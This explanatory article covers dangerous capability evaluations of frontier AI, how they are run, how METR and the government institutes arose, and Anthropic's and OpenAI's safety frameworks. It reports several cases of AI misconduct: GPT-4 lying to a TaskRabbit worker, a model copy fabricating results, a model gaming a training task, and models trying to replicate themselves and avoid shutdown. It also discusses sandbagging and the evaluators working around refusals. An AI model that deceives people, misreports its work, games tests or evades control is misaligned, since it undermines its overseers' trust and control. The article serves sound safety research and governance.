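# Dangerous capability evaluation: its rise in AI safety and how much it contributes to preventing catastrophe

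## What a dangerous capability evaluation is and how one is run

A dangerous capability evaluation is a test of whether an AI model can do something that could contribute to catastrophic harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, breaking into the computers that run a power grid, or copying itself onto outside servers and operating there beyond human control. Developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models, run these evaluations on their own products. AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models, also run them, as do third-party evaluators, which are organisations outside the developer that test its models or assess its risks. Companies consider the results when deciding whether to release a model, to whom, and with what protections.

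Dangerous capability evaluations differ from most other AI tests in the scale of harm they address. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, considered damage on the order of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. They listed nine abilities to test for: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-range planning, AI development, self-proliferation, and "situational awareness", which covers a model's knowledge that it is a model and its ability to tell a test from real use. Companies settled on a shorter list. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), which describes how members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, test their models, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations and autonomous AI research. Some developers also test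 a model's ability to deceive people and undermine their control over it.

### Capability, propensity and neighbouring kinds of test

Capability here means the potential to cause harm. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models, points out that actual harm also depends on where someone deploys the model, what the user intends and what filters screen its output. A dangerous capability evaluation measures what a model can do, whereas a propensity evaluation measures what it tends to do. A model might be able to write working malware but refuse nearly every request for it. Another might try to resist shutdown at every opportunity but lack the skill to succeed.

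A few clean successes are enough to establish a capability, but to show that a model lacks a harmful propensity, evaluators need to see good behaviour across a range of situations that nobody can list in full. Shevlane and colleagues called tests of propensity "alignment evaluations" and expected them to be harder to build than capability evaluations. Their example was a language model that states it has no objection to being shut down, which is little guide to what it would do with a real opportunity to prevent the shutdown.

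A benchmark is usually a fixed set of questions or problems that measures some general ability, such as graduate-level science. In a 2024 podcast interview, AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, the co-founder of the evaluation organisation METR said her team instead starts from a specific story of how something terrible could happen and works back to a measurement relevant to it. The result is a full protocol, which often includes benchmarks along with instructions for removing spurious failures and a list of signs that the measurement has gone wrong.

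Red-teaming is a looser term. It can mean adversarial probing for vulnerabilities, chiefly in a model's safeguards, as it does in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies in nine countries and the European Union. Other evaluators use it for any session in which experts test a model intensively, including sessions to find out what the model knows. Red-teaming counts as capability evaluation only when it tests what a model can do.

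### From a feared event to a decision

Suppose a company has trained a new model and is worried that it could help someone carry out a cyberattack. (The example is invented, but the procedure follows published practice.) The company begins with a threat model, a description of one route to serious harm. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) builds each threat model from an attacker, a method and a target. It recommends testing the "easiest" routes first, those that require the least sophisticated abilities, because a model that cannot help with these is unlikely to help with harder ones. The company chooses a scenario in which a person with general technical skills but no security training uses the model to find and exploit a flaw in a water utility's software.

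The next step is to work out which abilities that route requires. For the water utility, the attacker must find the flaw and write code that exploits it. Other threat models are harder to break down into abilities. Barnes told AXRP that when her team considered an AI system that sustains itself on computers it has acquired, they had to ask what it would spend its time doing. One answer was finding criminals willing to rent it servers while a government tried to stop the deal. In biology, experts look for bottlenecks, the steps at which most would-be attackers fail, such as hands-on laboratory work. If they pick the wrong one, a model may fail the test and still help an attacker in some way that nobody checked.

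Evaluators can't test a model by having it attack a real water utility, so they build proxy tasks, on which success should track success in a real attack. In cybersecurity the usual proxy is the capture-the-flag challenge. Evaluators hide a string of characters, the flag, in a practice computer system, and the model passes if it retrieves it. The company assembles 200 of these challenges, half on finding flaws and half on exploiting them. Such tasks are cheap to repeat and easy to grade, but they are less realistic. According to Barnes, the best stand-in for a real threat might be a single task that runs for weeks and uses thousands or tens of thousands of dollars of computing. Evaluators replace it with many shorter tasks, and then have to argue that these still track the danger.

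To interpret the model's score, the company needs human scores for comparison. It sets aside 50 challenges for the final test and pays two groups of people to attempt them with ordinary internet search. Technical people without security training solve 5 of the 50, or 10%, and junior security professionals solve 20, or 40%. The company therefore sets its capability threshold, the level of ability at which it requires stronger safeguards, at 40%, because a model at that level could help an amateur perform like a junior professional. It also sets an alarm at 30%, to leave a margin in case users later find ways to get better results from the model. It fixes both figures before the test so that nobody can change them after seeing the model's score.

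The next step is elicitation, the effort to get the model to show its full ability. Newly trained models refuse tasks, misread formats and submit work too early. Evaluators rewrite the prompts, supply tools such as a web browser, allow repeated attempts, and sometimes train the model further on similar problems. They may also use a version that hasn't been trained to refuse. The gains can be large. Phuong (2024), in *Dangerous Capability Evals*, reported that a few weeks of this work at Google DeepMind raised scores by roughly another 30%.

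How hard evaluators should try to draw out a model's capabilities depends on the attacker in the threat model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) recommends matching elicitation effort to the attacker's technical level and recording that choice in advance. An amateur will try some well-known tricks, while a state may train a stolen model on private collections of software flaws. Goemans and colleagues concede that evaluators cannot fully reproduce what a state could do this way.

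Elicitation can also overstate a model's capability if the evaluators tune their prompts on the same problems they use for the final score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Its rule of thumb is to keep a handful of items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score, with no overlap. The invented company splits its 200 problems into sets of 4, 146 and 50. Its unmodified model solves 12% of the tuning problems. The transcripts show that it refuses many problems on ethical grounds and gives up on others after one failed command. After the company trains away the refusals, adds a tool for running code and allows retries, the model solves 36%.

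The model finds 17 flags on the 50 reserved challenges, or 34%. Scoring is simple here because the model either finds the flag or doesn't. Written answers need a marking scheme from domain experts and a grader, often another language model whose marks the evaluators check against human ones. Someone should still read the transcripts, because a model can score well without using the skill being tested. *METR Updates & Research Directions* (Barnes, 2024) describes a task that required a model to train another model. The model being tested instead made small changes to the existing model's internal numbers and matched the reference performance without any training.

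The company now compares its 34% with its two lines. The measurement is rough because there were only fifty challenges. The standard error of a proportion *p* over *n* tasks is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), here √(0.34 × 0.66/50), or about 6.7 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 21% to 47%. The score is above the alarm, and the interval includes the threshold, so the company decides to act as though the model had crossed it. It limits the strongest cyber functions to customers it has vetted and monitors use for signs of attack planning. It also tightens security around the model's weights, the files of numbers that make up the model, because anyone who stole them could run the model without the company's filters. A worse result could have led it to postpone the release or pause further training. If the company had stopped at the untuned 12%, it would have concluded that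 the model was scarcely better than an amateur with a search engine and released it without these precautions.

Several companies have published frontier safety frameworks, which set out in advance how they will make such decisions. Each framework links capability thresholds to the safeguards the developer will apply when a model reaches them.

### Four formats and what they cost

Capture-the-flag challenges are agent tasks, one of four main evaluation formats. The quickest format to run is the question set, which measures what a model knows and how well it can instruct or troubleshoot. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written in 2024 after the institute's first year of testing, says automated tests of this sort take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. They cover a lot of ground quickly but don't resemble the way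 people use a model, and the institute would not draw strong claims from automated tests alone. Question sets also stop distinguishing between strong models at saturation, when models pass nearly all of a test.

In an agent task, evaluators connect the model to software that lets it use tools and act step by step inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment. This tests whether the model can carry out a long piece of work, not just describe it as it would in a question set. Phuong listed tasks such as setting up an email account and a Bitcoin address, each a small part of what a self-sustaining AI system would need. Running the tasks uses computing time, but building them takes more work, because skilled people must first check that each one is possible and fair. Barnes reported that obtaining human scores for one small group of AI research tasks took 44 days of expert labour.

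In expert probing, a specialist talks with the model for hours or days. The AI Security Institute's experts either walk through the steps of a particular crime to see where the model helps, or give it a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far it gets. A good virologist will notice subtle errors or alarmingly accurate answers that a marking scheme didn't anticipate. The work takes from a week or two to several weeks and covers few topics. Experts usually try each scenario only once, so chance affects the results more.

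An uplift study is an experiment comparing how well people do a task with and without an AI model's help. It comes closest to measuring what matters for misuse, which is how much the model helps someone who could already use a search engine. METR (2026) described one that ran for eight weeks in a biology laboratory. The organisers, working with the research group Active Site, randomly assigned 153 novices to a group with language models or a group with the internet only. The Frontier Model Forum calls such studies "extremely resource intensive" and doubts that developers could run one for every model. Money may not be the main constraint, since GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* puts the shortage of skilled staff first, especially people who can manage the operation, and adds that long trials do not fit commercial release schedules. Uplift studies also differ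 from real attacks because the organisers give participants a laboratory, materials and a clear goal, all of which a real attacker would have to find alone.

Evaluators therefore tend to start with cheap automated tests. A surprising score prompts manual work, and a worrying result there may justify bringing in experts or running a human trial. This approach depends on the cheaper tests catching what the more expensive ones would have caught, and the AI Security Institute listed whether they do as an open scientific question.

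### Unable, therefore safe

Developers and evaluators put capability first. The usual reason, as *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) states it, is that a system poses no unacceptable risk if it is not capable enough to cause serious harm even when it tries. If the invented model had solved only 3 of 50 challenges, the company would not yet have needed to know whether the model would refuse to help a criminal or had hidden aims of its own.

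Shevlane and colleagues proposed judging a model by what it could do *assuming* misuse, misalignment (aims at odds with its developers' intentions) or both. A test of the model's own inclinations cannot cover both risks, because someone could retrain a model that behaves well today. If a model fails the proposed standard, its developer needs very strong controls and strong evidence about its propensities. Otherwise, the developer can leave those harder questions for later.

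The inability argument often appears inside a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Goemans and colleagues contrast inability with two other grounds for calling a model safe, control and trustworthiness. In both, the model could do the harmful thing, but under control the safeguards around it prevent that, and under trustworthiness the model reliably will not do it. They chose inability for their template because they considered it the simplest and best understood of the three, and they noted that developers in 2024 were largely relying on it, whether or not they said so.

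The argument that a model is safe because it lacks an ability holds only until models gain that ability. Barnes said in October 2024 that she felt "pretty fine" about models that could not match what a person does in a day, because a system unable to pursue a goal for that long would struggle to carry out almost any threat model. Developers are working to push models past that level. Once a model reaches it, its developer has to argue that the model can be controlled or trusted, which takes different and less familiar evidence.

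Even before then, the argument depends on showing that the model cannot do something, which is hard to establish by testing. Propensity can also affect the result. A model might sandbag, or deliberately underperform on a test, and its low score would then reflect what it was inclined to show. Goemans and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were very unlikely to be capable of this, but they still gave it a separate branch in their argument, which required its own evidence.

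## How evaluation moved from the margins to government, 2021 to 2024

In 2021 no AI company had a frontier safety framework, and no government had an institute for testing advanced models. By the end of 2024 the United Kingdom and the United States each had one, and sixteen companies had promised to publish frameworks based on capability thresholds. A few people at one small nonprofit did much of the early work.

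### How other researchers regarded the work

Building tests was tedious. In a 2024 AXRP interview with Daniel Filan, Barnes called making evaluations and datasets "just not that fun". Someone has to find and organise people to attempt the tasks, then hunt for the many silly faults in the dataset. She said most researchers would rather not do this, and they can earn a fair share of the academic credit by publishing something without that effort. She complained that people confidently claimed models lacked some ability, such as reasoning about what other people believe, when a fifth of the answers in the underlying dataset looked wrong.

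Filan thought the problem extended across machine learning. He said the field often treats benchmarks as a side project, even though a good one can set the direction of research for years, as ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, did for image recognition. In his experience, people worried about existential risk from AI took more interest in this work than academics did, though he said he might have that impression because he paid more attention to the first group.

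Both speakers were looking back from 2024 and talking mostly about benchmarks in general. Their remarks are fair evidence that measurement was laborious and poorly rewarded, but weak evidence that AI safety researchers looked down on dangerous capability evaluation in its first years. At least one major funder of AI safety work took measurement seriously early on. Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* (2021) listed "measuring and forecasting risks" first among four research directions. The others were better human feedback, interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and honest AI. Applicants could ask for up to $1 million.

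In an early appeal, *Call for research on evaluating alignment (funding + advice available)*, Barnes offered to fund people to measure misalignment in existing models and told them that they did not need much experience in machine learning or programming. The low requirements could reflect the work's low status or just a shortage of applicants. She was asking for tests of alignment, which fall under propensity evaluation.

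Some alignment researchers denied that capability testing was alignment research, a term they kept for work on making models behave well. In one online argument, after the US government had set up its institute, a researcher objected to using the label for studies of whether models can do particular things, but readily granted that designing such studies might take cutting-edge research. This was a disagreement about what to call the work, and it doesn't show that the field thought the work unserious.

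The field was small. In a talk at an effective altruism conference in 2023, Barnes said her team had received fewer applications than it wanted, apparently because people assumed it already had plenty of candidates. Shevlane and colleagues wrote that spring that very few existing evaluations deliberately targeted harm on an extreme scale. But the field did not stay obscure for long. Holden Karnofsky, who helped promote the first company frameworks, recalled in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that there was already a lot of interest in dangerous capability testing when that effort began. Evaluation's prominence later drew attacks, including the essay *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, which calls it a "go-to project" for people trying to prevent human extinction.

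### A threshold and a failed trial

Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022 for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit run by Paul Christiano, who had also worked at OpenAI. The two began working out what tests a careful AI company should run and how it should respond to the results. Their project grew into a team called ARC Evals. According to the dates in METR's *Updates*, the team announced in September 2023 that it would become a separate organisation, and in December it took the name METR, for Model Evaluation and Threat Research.

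The team concentrated on whether anyone could get a model, with further training if necessary, to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown in the real world. Barnes gave two reasons for this choice in her 2023 talk. First, many stories of AI catastrophe include a stage at which a system multiplies and becomes hard to switch off, whether it started from stolen weights or from unmonitored paid access. Second, this stage should come before some of the more exotic dangers, because a model that cannot make a small change to its own supporting code without breaking it is unlikely to redesign itself. She acknowledged that the threshold would miss a model with narrow scientific skill that helped someone make a biological weapon, or one that nudged millions of users in the same direction.

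The threshold was deliberately cautious. Barnes told the magazine *Asterisk* in *Crash Testing GPT-4* (2023) that her team asked whether a model could plausibly replicate "assuming no human resistance". The team set aside whether people would notice the copies and shut them down, and whether the model could earn enough money to support itself in competition with other AI systems.

Barnes illustrated the test with text-davinci-003, then one of OpenAI's most capable public models. Her team connected it to a scaffolding program, ordinary code that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. The model could run code on a server, reason in writing, or delegate work to a new copy of itself. Its task was to improve the scaffolding so that the prompt showed how much room was left in the context window, the most text a model can take in at once.

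The first copy divided the job up sensibly and told a second copy to find where the code already dealt with the context window. The second copy searched the file, found nothing, and saved a blank notes file. It then checked the notes, wrote that it had found some matches, and made up a summary of them. The first copy had to continue from this false report.

Barnes said further training might have stopped the model from inventing results, but it had too many other problems. It confused the server, the scaffolding and its own weights with one another, lost track of long jobs, and quite often deleted all the files on its server. She didn't think anyone could get it to complete the task. A few years earlier, it would hardly have made sense to ask whether a language model could replicate itself. Now an evaluator could report that a model had completed the first three steps and failed at the fourth,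 and could test the fourth step again on the next model.

### GPT-4, Claude and the twelve tasks

The team next tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, both before their wider release. OpenAI had approached ARC as part of a general red-teaming programme. One task was to use a credit card to set up a server running a copy of the model.

The set-up was makeshift. GPT-4 had no good way to use the internet, so a person acted as its browser, clicking on whatever it named and describing the pages. Barnes's team could not fine-tune the model (train it further on examples of the tasks), so they corrected by hand some of the mistakes they thought fine-tuning would remove, or had the model propose several actions and picked the most promising.

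In one episode that became famous, GPT-4 could not solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated visitors, and tried to get help from a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning, which the evaluators could see, that it should not reveal that it was one, and told the worker that it had a vision impairment. This showed that a model could get past an obstacle by lying to a stranger, at least with a human operating the browser, but running a business or renting servers would require much more. Shevlane and colleagues cited the same messages as an example of how testing itself can harm people outside the laboratory.

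ARC concluded that neither model could replicate by itself, although both managed several of the necessary parts. Before GPT-4's release, the team also forecast how soon the public would find ways to get more out of the model than the evaluators had. Barnes told Filan that users discovered less than the team expected, which modestly supports ARC's conclusion.

METR later described these trials as "informal pilots" of what an audit might involve, in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, correcting outsiders who tended to treat them as safety inspections. The team had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and without the access that a proper evaluation needed, and there was no formal expectation that its findings would affect the release decision. Thomas Broadley, a software developer at ARC Evals, thought the GPT-4 test was a good first step but should not become the standard.

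In August 2023, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues gave a fuller account in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. They named the capability "autonomous replication and adaptation" and said a system has it to the extent that it can make money, buy computing power, install and improve itself on new machines, and recognise when a plan has failed and try another. They did not require that the system be able to escape from its developer, because its weights might already have been stolen or leaked.

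They built four agents, three from versions of GPT-4 and one from Claude, and gave each twelve tasks. The easiest was finding a password in a file system. Harder ones included setting up a Bitcoin wallet, making a phone call through an online service, and installing an open-source language model on a rented server. The hardest were fine-tuning a model to handle longer texts and stealing a real student's university password by phishing, with the student's consent.

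The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In the phishing attempt, the GPT-4 agent took more than a hundred actions and drafted a plausible invitation from Harvard, but based it on research about someone else with the target's name. It also refused ten times to continue. The evaluators replaced each refusal with a statement that the model would make a plan, and the agent usually carried on.

Kinniment and colleagues concluded that the agents were "far from capable" of replicating in the wild, since they failed at tasks considerably easier than surviving there. The researchers would not say the same of the next generation of models, or even of the same models after fine-tuning. Broadley more bluntly called the result weak evidence about GPT-4. He had reproduced most of the work in a week and thought many experienced programmers could do the same. He said rough, one-off tests were easy to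 make, unlike reproducible ones.

### From a test to a proposal for governments

These experiments gave a few companies some information about a few models. In May 2023 Shevlane and colleagues set out how a government might use such tests. The 21 co-authors included staff of three competing companies, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They also included Christiano, the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, and researchers at universities and policy institutes, some of whom had criticized the companies.

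Shevlane and colleagues called evaluation "critical governance infrastructure" and compared it with the tests that regulators already rely on for food, drugs, airliners and cars. Draft European law then focused on risky uses of AI, such as hiring. The researchers argued that a sufficiently capable model could be dangerous even in a use that looked harmless, so regulators also needed a way to examine the model itself.

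Under their scheme, a developer planning a large training run first tests smaller or earlier models and tries to forecast what the new one will be able to do. It then tests the new model at intervals during training. Worrying results should lead it to delay the run, stop it, change the training method or train a weaker model. Before release, the developer prepares a risk assessment and gives outside researchers and independent auditors access to the model. It continues testing after release because users discover new behaviour and updates change the model. Even use inside the company might need testing first, since a model that helps write the company's software could insert flaws into it. In a mature system, an outside auditor or a regulator might have to approve risky training runs.

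The paper proposed that policymakers track dangerous capabilities through formal reporting, pay for outside testing, require external audits of highly capable systems, and write the tests into the rules on deployment. It also gave warnings that later sponsors of evaluation did not always repeat. Evaluation is necessary but not sufficient, nobody will foresee some routes to disaster, and too much trust in good results could lead a company to release a dangerous model.

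### The first company frameworks

Meanwhile, ARC Evals was working on what companies should promise. Barnes, Christiano and their colleague Hjalmar Wijk had been discussing this since late 2022. At first they favoured a fairly open requirement, under which a company would write a safety case and someone would review it. Later they considered a detailed standard that would require specific safeguards for specific test results.

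The detailed version proved unworkable. Google already had teams and isolated machines for protecting sensitive user data, so it could meet a demanding security rule fairly easily, while OpenAI would have had to build much of that from scratch. A single standard had to be either full of exceptions or far stricter than necessary. The team therefore settled on letting each company choose its own red lines, the results at which it would stop scaling up its models, and hoped that outside pressure would make these limits stricter over time. Today's frameworks differ partly because of that compromise.

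Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and ARC Evals published its own account of the idea a week later. Barnes credited her team with most of the emphasis on red lines but said that Anthropic had done some independent work on the idea. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels and placed existing models at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it passed a test of autonomous replication or increased the risk of misuse in cyberattacks or in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic committed to testing every three months, or whenever "effective compute", a measure of training effort that also counts better methods, had grown fourfold. It added a sixfold safety buffer so that the tests would give early warning.

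Broadley thought better versions of such policies would reduce catastrophic risk, but he soon listed gaps in Anthropic's policy. He said Anthropic had not shown that the buffer was large enough or that the replication test was the right one. He also found the boundaries between levels vague and wanted more frequent testing. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Barnes found Anthropic's commitments to stop fairly clear, but she read OpenAI's passage on security more as a promise to have good security than as a promise to stop without it.

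### Bletchley, the institutes and Seoul

Politicians had become interested in AI by then. ChatGPT was released in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, and that spring the British government set aside £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI. In July the White House obtained voluntary promises from seven companies, including a promise to have their systems tested before release by both their own staff and outsiders.

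The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, invited governments and companies to a summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Before it opened, his government asked the leading developers to publish their safety policies on topics including "responsible capability scaling" and model evaluation. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that developers of the most powerful systems have a particular responsibility to make them safe, partly through testing and evaluation. Several governments and companies also agreed that states should help test new models before and after release.

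That same week, Britain turned its taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, and the United States announced its own AI Safety Institute within the standards agency NIST. A US executive order signed on 30 October had just required developers of the largest models to report the results of their safety tests to the government. Barnes pointed out to Filan that it was unclear whether the government could make a company run any tests, so a company might comply by reporting the results of sloppy ones.

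Some of the people who had designed the proposals went on to work for the institutes. Christiano became head of AI safety at the US institute in April 2024. Jade Leung, who was at OpenAI when she co-wrote the paper with Shevlane, became chief technology officer of the British one. Barnes told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in 2025 that METR was trying out forms of oversight and had imagined that someone else, perhaps the institutes, would run the official version.

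At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, stating the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable without adequate safeguards. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The commitments were voluntary, and each company could set its own thresholds, much as ARC Evals had come to recommend. Governments at Seoul also agreed to link their institutes in an international network.

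Early proposals put more emphasis on checks before and during training than the institutes later did in practice. Barnes told *Asterisk* in June 2023 that a company should have to pass an evaluation before building a much larger model, not only before releasing one. She wanted models beyond GPT-4 to grow in small steps, each with its own checks, rather than through a hundredfold increase in computing at once. Shevlane and colleagues also put training first. But the institutes' early arrangements with companies centred on access to finished models shortly before release. By then a company has already paid for the model, its staff may be using it, and someone could steal it.

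### Why governments and companies took up this idea

Evaluation was one of several proposed ways to reduce the risks of AI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Other advocates wanted limits on the computing power used for training, licences for developers, or legal liability for damage. Alignment and interpretability researchers hoped to make the models themselves safe, though they could not say when they would succeed.

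The appeal of conditional commitments to companies is the best-documented part of the explanation for evaluation's rise, because their promoters wrote about it at the time. Karnofsky had argued in an earlier essay that a promise to pause under certain conditions could win support from people who disagreed with his estimate of the risks and would never accept an immediate pause. Barnes made a similar case in her 2023 talk. Safety researchers and company staff disagreed partly about what future models would do, so a company that did not expect alarming results soon could agree now to act on them later. Signing such a promise required little of companies at the time, which helps explain why they signed and also makes their signatures weak evidence of what they would do once keeping it required real sacrifice.

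The evaluators' stated neutrality also helped, though this is an inference. ARC Evals said on its website that it did not advocate faster or slower AI progress and aimed only to assess the risks accurately. A company could let in such a team more easily than a group campaigning to halt its work. OpenAI and Anthropic also controlled what the team could see and publish, so granting early access carried little risk of embarrassment.

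Barnes was also open about wanting to write a good set of standards and persuade some friendly companies to adopt them before governments became heavily involved, and then ask governments to make them compulsory. She said people are happy to use your work if it saves them from doing it themselves. Karnofsky likewise hoped that governments would treat voluntary company practices as a "floor" for regulation if political will was strong. If it was weak, he thought those practices might be the best anyone could get.

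Events followed roughly that order. The tests of GPT-4 came in early 2023, the governance proposal in May, Anthropic's framework in September, Bletchley in November and Seoul the following spring. Barnes credits the British government with pushing companies towards frameworks at Bletchley, and staff who moved into the institutes could plausibly have brought the ideas with them. This does not prove that ARC Evals' work led officials to choose evaluation, because they had their own reasons to favour it. States already test cars and medicines, and an institute could hire experts and start work without waiting for a legislature. The result of a phishing test is also far easier to show a minister than an argument about the goals of future systems.

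Capability testing had a further advantage over the alignment tests that Shevlane and colleagues had proposed alongside it, because someone had already tested whether models could do dangerous things. Barnes said in her 2023 talk that her team felt safe only because the models could not do them.

The people who made these choices still disagree about whether governments would have accepted anything stronger. Some who argued at the time for direct limits on AI development think the safety community wasted its best opportunity on conditional promises. Others answer that officials in 2023 had almost no interest in slowing AI down, and that a pause then would have given up useful years of research on models that were not yet very dangerous.

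## What company policies and laws now ask of evaluation

By late 2026, twelve companies had published frontier safety frameworks, and the European Union, California, New York and Illinois had written parts of this approach into law. Most of these rules require a developer to add safeguards or explain itself in writing after a worrying evaluation result. Only a few would stop the developer from training or releasing the model, and most of those are the companies' own promises, which they can change.

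### Anthropic before and after February 2026

Anthropic's 2023 policy attached stricter safeguards to particular test results. The company began to loosen that link in October 2024, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It stopped naming the evaluations in advance and instead required staff to make a case that a model was far enough from each capability threshold. It dropped the sixfold safety buffer because it could not justify a precise figure. It also lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, because three months had left teams too little time to improve their methods. Autonomous replication, which would have triggered stricter safeguards under the first policy, became a "checkpoint" that prompted further study.

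Anthropic also admitted that it had not always followed its own rules exactly, in a review of the policy's first year that it keeps on its policy updates page (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of evaluations three days late. Some tests left out basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step, and in one domain staff had not designed the tests to establish the buffer. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

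A version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* from about May 2025 kept the main rule. The company could deploy or even store a model if it was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or if it had passed one and Anthropic had put the required safeguards in place. If Anthropic needed time to install the safeguards, it could use temporary measures to reduce the risk. Evaluations determined which condition applied, and the rule held regardless of what Anthropic's competitors were doing.

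Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended that. Anthropic argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. It said that if a careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that this had not happened yet. For each threshold, the policy now lists measures that Anthropic plans to take regardless of what other companies do, and separately lists more demanding ones that it recommends to the whole industry but will not commit to following alone.

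Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and the higher one if it can stand in for one of the world's few hundred leading specialists in designing new ones. The third covers AI systems with enough access and skill to commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. The fourth covers automated research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause.

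Anthropic defines that doubling as two years of progress in one. If developers' computing power and the efficiency of their methods each triple in a normal year, a ninefold gain, then a doubled year would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). In July the company added that a model has not crossed the threshold if the overall rate of progress stays level, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. A benchmark can't settle whether a model has crossed the threshold, because someone has to estimate how fast the field is moving, how fast it would move without AI, and what explains the difference.

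Anthropic had run into this problem two weeks before the rewrite. On 10 February it concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the research threshold, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a report on the model's risk of sabotage without waiting for the model to cross a threshold that would require one.

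When a model can help make known weapons, Anthropic promises to keep its existing protections: input and output filters, vetting for users who need exemptions, rewards for finding ways around the filters, and security controls on the weights. For automated research, it plans to log all critical AI development inside the company and use AI to search the logs for threats. It recommends a much stricter standard for the industry at that point. A developer should have a strong argument that neither its own chief executive nor teams backed by the most capable states could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not guarantee that it will meet this standard itself.

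Anthropic still promises to delay development or deployment in two situations, both involving a model that has crossed the research threshold. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. Before going ahead, it must be able to argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and it must match their precautions before going ahead. Anthropic does not promise to delay if a reckless competitor is close behind, although it says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances too. Whether a dangerous result stops the company therefore depends partly on what it knows about other companies' models, and it admits that it will often not know enough.

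Anthropic now reports evaluation results mainly in its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Each report sets out the evidence on capabilities and behaviour, the safeguards, the remaining risk and the reasons for thinking the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do next. If they rely largely on the argument that other developers' models pose similar risks, they also need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the company's directors and has no financial stake in it. Anthropic must commission an outside review if a report covers a model past the research threshold and the report's redactions would prevent an outside researcher from judging its conclusions. The trust can also request an outside review.

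GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concluded that a company should be honest about its constraints rather than retain commitments it will not follow. GovAI thought the overall effect would depend on how Anthropic implemented the changes and how other companies reacted. The argument about honesty is reasonable, but the change has drawbacks even if Anthropic behaves well. Before February 2026, an outsider who knew a model's test results and safeguards could tell whether the policy allowed its release. Now the outsider has to assess a long argument, and a bad result has no fixed consequence in the situation Anthropic considers likely enough to plan for.

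### OpenAI's rule for critical capabilities

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) keeps the older kind of rule. It sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three areas, which are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools available in 2021 did. It reaches Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole engineering process through laboratory equipment without human intervention. In self-improvement, one sign of Critical is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

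If a model reaches High in biology or cyber, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards against misuse before deploying it. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. No other rule in the three companies' frameworks ties a capability finding to a halt in development as directly. The rule's weakness is that OpenAI had not yet written the Critical standard when it adopted the rule, so the company decides what will end the halt.

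The findings come from two kinds of test. OpenAI runs automated "scalable evaluations" on every model within the framework's scope and sets "indicative thresholds" for them in advance. In biology, these tests cover five stages, from the idea for a weapon to its release. If the results are unclear or worrying, the company can order "deep dives", such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies. Although testers use the best tools available and a version of the model that rarely refuses, OpenAI treats any single result as a lower bound on what people might later get the model to do.

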